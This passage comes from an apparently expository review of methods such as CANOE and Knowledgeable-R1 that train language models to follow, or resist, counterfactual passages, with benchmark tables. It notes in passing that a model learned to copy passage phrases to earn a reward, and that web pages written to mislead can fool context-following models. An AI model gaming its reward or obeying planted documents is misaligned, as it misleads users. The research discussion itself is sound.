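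Si and colleagues added the second reward because, when they rewarded only short answers in early experiments, the model learned to copy phrases from the passage even when the task was to write a summary. Its average score for writing quality was 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method.

But this reward does little to discourage silent supplementation. With a true passage, the model can answer "Japan" from memory on the second run even if its long answer was vague. With a false passage, the long answer must contain "South Korea", but it can also include remembered facts. For example, it could add that Mario first appeared in *Donkey Kong* and still earn the full reward, even if the passage never mentioned that game.

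### What CANOE gains

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before training, after ordinary supervised training on the same 10,000 examples, and after CANOE. In the first five rows, the score is the percentage of responses that contain the expected answer. In the last three, it is the percentage of responses in which MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, judged that every statement follows from the source text.

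| Benchmark | Material | Before | Supervised | CANOE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | false passages | 58.2 | 70.3 | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| CNQ | passages with swapped names | 45.2 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| FaithEval | false passages, multiple choice | 52.0 | 43.0 | 74.6 | 47.5 |
| FiQA | true passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 84.9 | 79.6 |
| FollowRAG | retrieved passages, answer may be missing | 44.8 | 21.0 | 51.7 | 57.8 |
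| XSum | news articles to summarize | 64.2 | 62.2 | 74.4 | 80.7 |
| WikiLarge | text to simplify | 77.1 | 74.2 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| CLAPNQ | questions with long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 64.9 | 70.3 |

CANOE raised the average from 57.4 to 73.6 percent, a gain of 16.2 points. The paper's headline gain of 22.6 points uses a stricter measure that requires short answers to match exactly. Part of that gain comes from the model learning to give shorter answers. On FiQA, exact matches rose from 11.4 to 82.7 percent, but the model's responses already contained the right answer 59.3 percent of the time before training.

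The small CANOE model's average is higher than GPT-4o's 65.3 percent only because repeating a false passage counts as correct in three of the eight rows. On the other five, GPT-4o averages 75.3 percent and CANOE 72.1. The result is an achievement for a model of this size, but it mostly shows that CANOE follows false passages more readily than GPT-4o.

The ConFiQA result is also the least surprising, because Si and colleagues followed the ConFiQA team in choosing entities and relations. CNQ is a better test of transfer because it uses the 2021 name-swapping method, which differs from CANOE's way of writing passages. The score on CNQ still rose by 28.2 points. FaithEval has a different format, multiple-choice questions, and the score on it rose by 22.6 points.

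Supervised training transferred much less well. It raised scores on ConFiQA and CNQ but lowered them on FaithEval and FollowRAG, leaving the average slightly below the untrained model's. The training method may not be the only cause of the difference, because CANOE also has the model write out its reasoning before it answers.

The false passages seem to account for only part of the improvement. When Si and colleagues replaced them with true ones, average accuracy on the first five benchmarks still rose from 51.9 to 67.8 percent, while the full method reached 73.1 percent. So about three quarters of the gain didn't require conflict with memory. The paper does not break this result down by benchmark, and the false passages may well matter more on the three conflict sets.

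### Reasoning, long answers and missing evidence

CANOE also helped on questions that combine several facts. ConFiQA has separate parts for simple questions, multi-step questions, and multi-step questions with several false facts. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on the simple questions and from 49.1 to 79.8 percent on the hardest ones. CANOE's training data included multi-step questions with false facts, so these gains don't show that practice with swapped names teaches reasoning.

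Scores also improved on summaries and long answers, which are less similar to the training data. But after training, about a quarter of the news summaries and a third of the CLAPNQ answers still contained at least one statement that MiniCheck could not trace to the source. The model could have remembered or invented these statements. MiniCheck is also a language model, so it could wrongly label a remembered fact as supported.

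How models handle insufficient evidence after this training remains largely untested. FollowRAG is the only benchmark here in which the passages may lack the answer, and it marks any response that contains the true answer as correct. When the passages lack the answer, a model can therefore score by recalling it from memory but not by declining to answer. CANOE's gain of 6.9 points could come from better reading, more use of memory, or both. FaithEval includes a task with unanswerable questions, which would have been more informative, but Si and colleagues used only its counterfactual task.

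CANOE's rewards may discourage a model from declining to answer, because "the passage doesn't say" never matches the expected answer. One of the paper's examples may show this effect. Asked what Greeks say when they break plates, the Qwen model without CANOE training replied that the passages did not mention it. The CANOE-trained version cited a television comedy in which a character breaks plates and shouts "Opa!", and inferred that Greeks might say this. It added that the word often expresses joy or approval. The paper presents this answer as an improvement, and it is more useful, but the paper doesn't include the passage, so a reader can't tell whether the meaning of "Opa!" came from the evidence or from memory.

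### A dataset of 99,094 altered passages

Faithfulness-QA, which Ju and colleagues released in April 2026, has 99,094 examples, about ten times as many as CANOE's 10,000. About half come from SQuAD and half from TriviaQA. As in the 2021 test, a program replaces the answer throughout the passage with another name, date or number of the same type. The replacements come from a bank of 76,953. The program discarded 43.3 percent of the original questions, mostly because it could not recognize the answer as a name, date or number.

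Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples they sampled passed four automatic checks, which confirmed that the new name was present, the old one was gone, the passage had changed, and its length was still reasonable. This is limited evidence of quality because the filters used to build the dataset already guaranteed two of these results, none of the checks tests meaning, and all 200 examples came from the SQuAD half.

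The paper's examples from TriviaQA show errors that such checks can miss. In one, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois". Another asks which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The new answer is "Sri Lanka", but the altered passage, as printed, still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. If the dataset contains this version, the example would train a model to contradict its passage. The program could cause this kind of error because it may match an answer to a longer name that contains it and replace only that name, leaving the answer elsewhere in the text.

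Ju and colleagues did not train or test any model on the data, so its effect on how much models rely on memory is unknown. They acknowledge that an AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision. The dataset has no passages that lack an answer, so training a model to report missing evidence would require adding some.

### Learning from 16 to 256 examples

Kehelella and Dutta (2026), in *CoffeQA*, train on far fewer examples, between 16 and 256. Their aim is distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. Half of the examples are ordinary questions with passages, and the rest repeat those questions with altered passages.

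GPT-4o-mini proposes a similar but different answer and edits the passage as little as possible to support it, updating any references that depend on the old name. This could avoid some errors that a simple replacement program makes, such as leaving the wrong pronoun in place.

The teacher then screens each altered passage with a score, where lower is better:

score = (penalty with passage / penalty without passage) / (agreement + δ)

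The penalty is large when the teacher assigns the new answer a low probability. Agreement measures how closely the teacher's own answer matches the new one, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the new answer is "Brazil" and the passage raises its probability from 1 to 80 percent, the penalty falls from 6.64 to 0.32 bits, a ratio of about 0.05. The passage's score is low, which is good, if the teacher also answers "Brazil" (agreement 1), but very large if the teacher answers "Ukraine" (agreement 0).

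This screening removes badly written passages, but it also removes good ones when the teacher answers from memory instead of from the passage. The student is therefore not trained on the conflicts that its teacher handles worst.

Unlike Ju and colleagues, Kehelella and Dutta tested trained models. Each figure below is an average F1 score.

| Test | T5, ordinary examples | T5, CoffeQA | Qwen2.5, ordinary examples | Qwen2.5, CoffeQA |
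|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five familiar question sets | 66.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Three unfamiliar sets | 53.4 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 57.8 |
| Passages with swapped answers | 66.7 | 69.6 | 49.2 | 53.6 |

The T5 student, with 220 million parameters, gained about as much on ordinary passages as on swapped ones, so it may just have improved at reading comprehension in general. The Qwen student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained almost three times as much on swapped passages as on ordinary ones, which is better evidence that it relied less on memory. Both students gained little on unfamiliar question sets.

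The comparison also favors CoffeQA because the students trained on ordinary examples got the questions with the lowest teacher confidence. The paper shows that these make poor training material. In a separate experiment, training on 100 such examples gave an average F1 of about 66, compared with 72 to 73 for 100 examples from the higher confidence ranges. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but choosing easier questions might have helped more than adding altered passages.

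### Whether the training lasts

Developers often train a model further after teaching it to follow the passages it is given, for example to improve its style or adapt it to a company's documents. This further training could make the model less likely to follow the passages. None of these studies reports testing this directly by training a CANOE model on something else and then repeating the conflict tests.

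Instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, provides indirect evidence. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after this stage. They gave each model a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, either in one sentence or in a longer passage that presents him as an NBA player. The table shows how often each model followed the claim, in percent.

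| Model | One sentence, before | One sentence, after | Passage, before | Passage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

When the evidence was a single sentence, instruction training cut the rate at which models followed it by 41 to 50 percentage points. Most of this effect disappeared when the evidence was a fluent passage, so the problem may be smaller for pipelines that supply full passages. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that training a model on many answers it already knows makes it rely more on memory.

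Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affected the choice between the two answers. Eight or nine of the top ten were the same before and after instruction training, which mostly changed how strongly these heads acted. If counterfactual training also works by adjusting existing parts, later training could adjust them back, but Pandere and colleagues did not test a model with counterfactual training.

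### The risk of believing false documents

Training a model to follow counterfactual passages teaches it to repeat false statements. Llama gave the false answer to 52.0 percent of the FaithEval questions before CANOE training and 74.6 percent after. Si and colleagues count the increase as greater faithfulness, whereas *ClashEval* would count the same answers as errors.

Which of these is right depends on where the documents come from. A law firm that asks about its own contracts wants to know what they contain, even if the terms are odd. A system that searches the open web may retrieve a page written to mislead it, and a model that follows its context more closely is then easier to fool. Sun and colleagues also warn that making a model rely more on its context can do harm when its memory should take priority.

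Counterfactual training adds less risk for models that already follow almost anything in a prompt. Four of the five recent models that Jeripity Venkata tested followed a single false sentence nearly every time without this training. It could hardly make them follow short, clear statements more often, so it would also bring little benefit there.

### Training a model to resist its passages

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which models trust retrieved text too much. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, trains a model to stick with a correct answer from memory when the retrieved passages are misleading.

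The model answers each question several times without passages and several times with them. The training program computes how probable each answer written without passages would be with the passages present, then pools both groups and rewards the correct answers. If the model answers "Canberra" from memory and the passage names Sydney, training makes "Canberra" more probable even when the model is given that passage.

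Passages are usually helpful, so this competition would tend to teach the model to stop answering from memory. To prevent that, the method multiplies the penalty for a bad answer from memory by a factor between 0.01 and 1, which it adjusts during training. On ConFiQA the factor fell to 0.01 within eight steps, so training almost stopped penalizing wrong answers from memory.

The paper reports an average gain of 22.89 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B across the three parts of ConFiQA, compared with a baseline trained by reinforcement learning on questions with passages but without the answers from memory. The gain covers only questions that came with a false passage and that the model had answered correctly without any passage. The table gives the percentage of true answers on that subset and on all questions with false passages.

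| Questions | Prompting only | Baseline | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, simple | 28.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Known, multi-step | 32.5 | 57.6 | 89.6 |
| Known, several false facts | 19.8 | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| All, simple | 11.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 |
| All, multi-step | 13.5 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| All, several false facts | 8.1 | 19.7 | 37.3 |

Testing only known questions is reasonable, since a model can't use a fact it never learned to reject a false passage. Almost all of the gain comes from the harder questions, and the gain on simple ones was only 3.5 points. The average gain over all questions with false passages was 12.7 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was 10.4 points on known questions and 8.2 on all questions.

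These gains came with little loss of accuracy when the passages were true. Across the two models, accuracy on all questions with true passages changed by between −4.3 and +0.9 points from the baseline. The paper's summary says "without degradation", which is not quite accurate, but the loss is small enough to accept for somebody who expects misleading documents. According to the paper, giving more weight to answers based on passages can eliminate this loss while keeping most of the gains.

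The harder problem is that the model has to decide which source is wrong using only the passage and its own memory. When the passage was right and the model's memory wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 3.1 points below the baseline on one set of multi-step questions and 1.0 point above it on the simple questions. These results are reassuring, but the tests don't separate facts that were true during training and have since changed, such as who holds an office, from other wrong memories. Those memories may be strong, and they are the ones an operator most wants an updated document to correct.

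Knowledgeable-R1 also rewards answering from memory when the passages are irrelevant. On a Chinese pharmacists' exam with unhelpful passages, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 62.2 to 67.6 percent. A student would welcome the improvement, but an operator who wanted answers based only on the supplied text would count every answer from memory as a failure. Neither CANOE nor Knowledgeable-R1 rewards the model for telling the user that its memory and the passages disagree.

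### What the training changes

CANOE and Knowledgeable-R1 both use reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models of about the same size, and both papers test on ConFiQA. They differ mainly in which answer earns the reward. After CANOE training, Qwen2.5-7B gave the false passage's answer to 75.2 percent of the ConFiQA questions, up from 61.0 percent. After Knowledgeable-R1 training, the same model gave the true answer to between 66.0 and 89.6 percent of the questions whose answers it knew, despite false passages.

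This suggests that such training mainly teaches a model which source to prefer. Si and colleagues have direct evidence that the model still remembers the facts. When they removed the passages from FaithEval and asked for the true answers, the CANOE models did about as well as models without that training. In the formula for an evidence bottleneck, training changes the weights w, but the weights still contain the remembered facts.

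Training a model to prefer the passage also helps only when the passage contains an answer. If a passage about Super Mario omits where he comes from, a CANOE model can still recall "Japan", and it was never rewarded in training for leaving that out.
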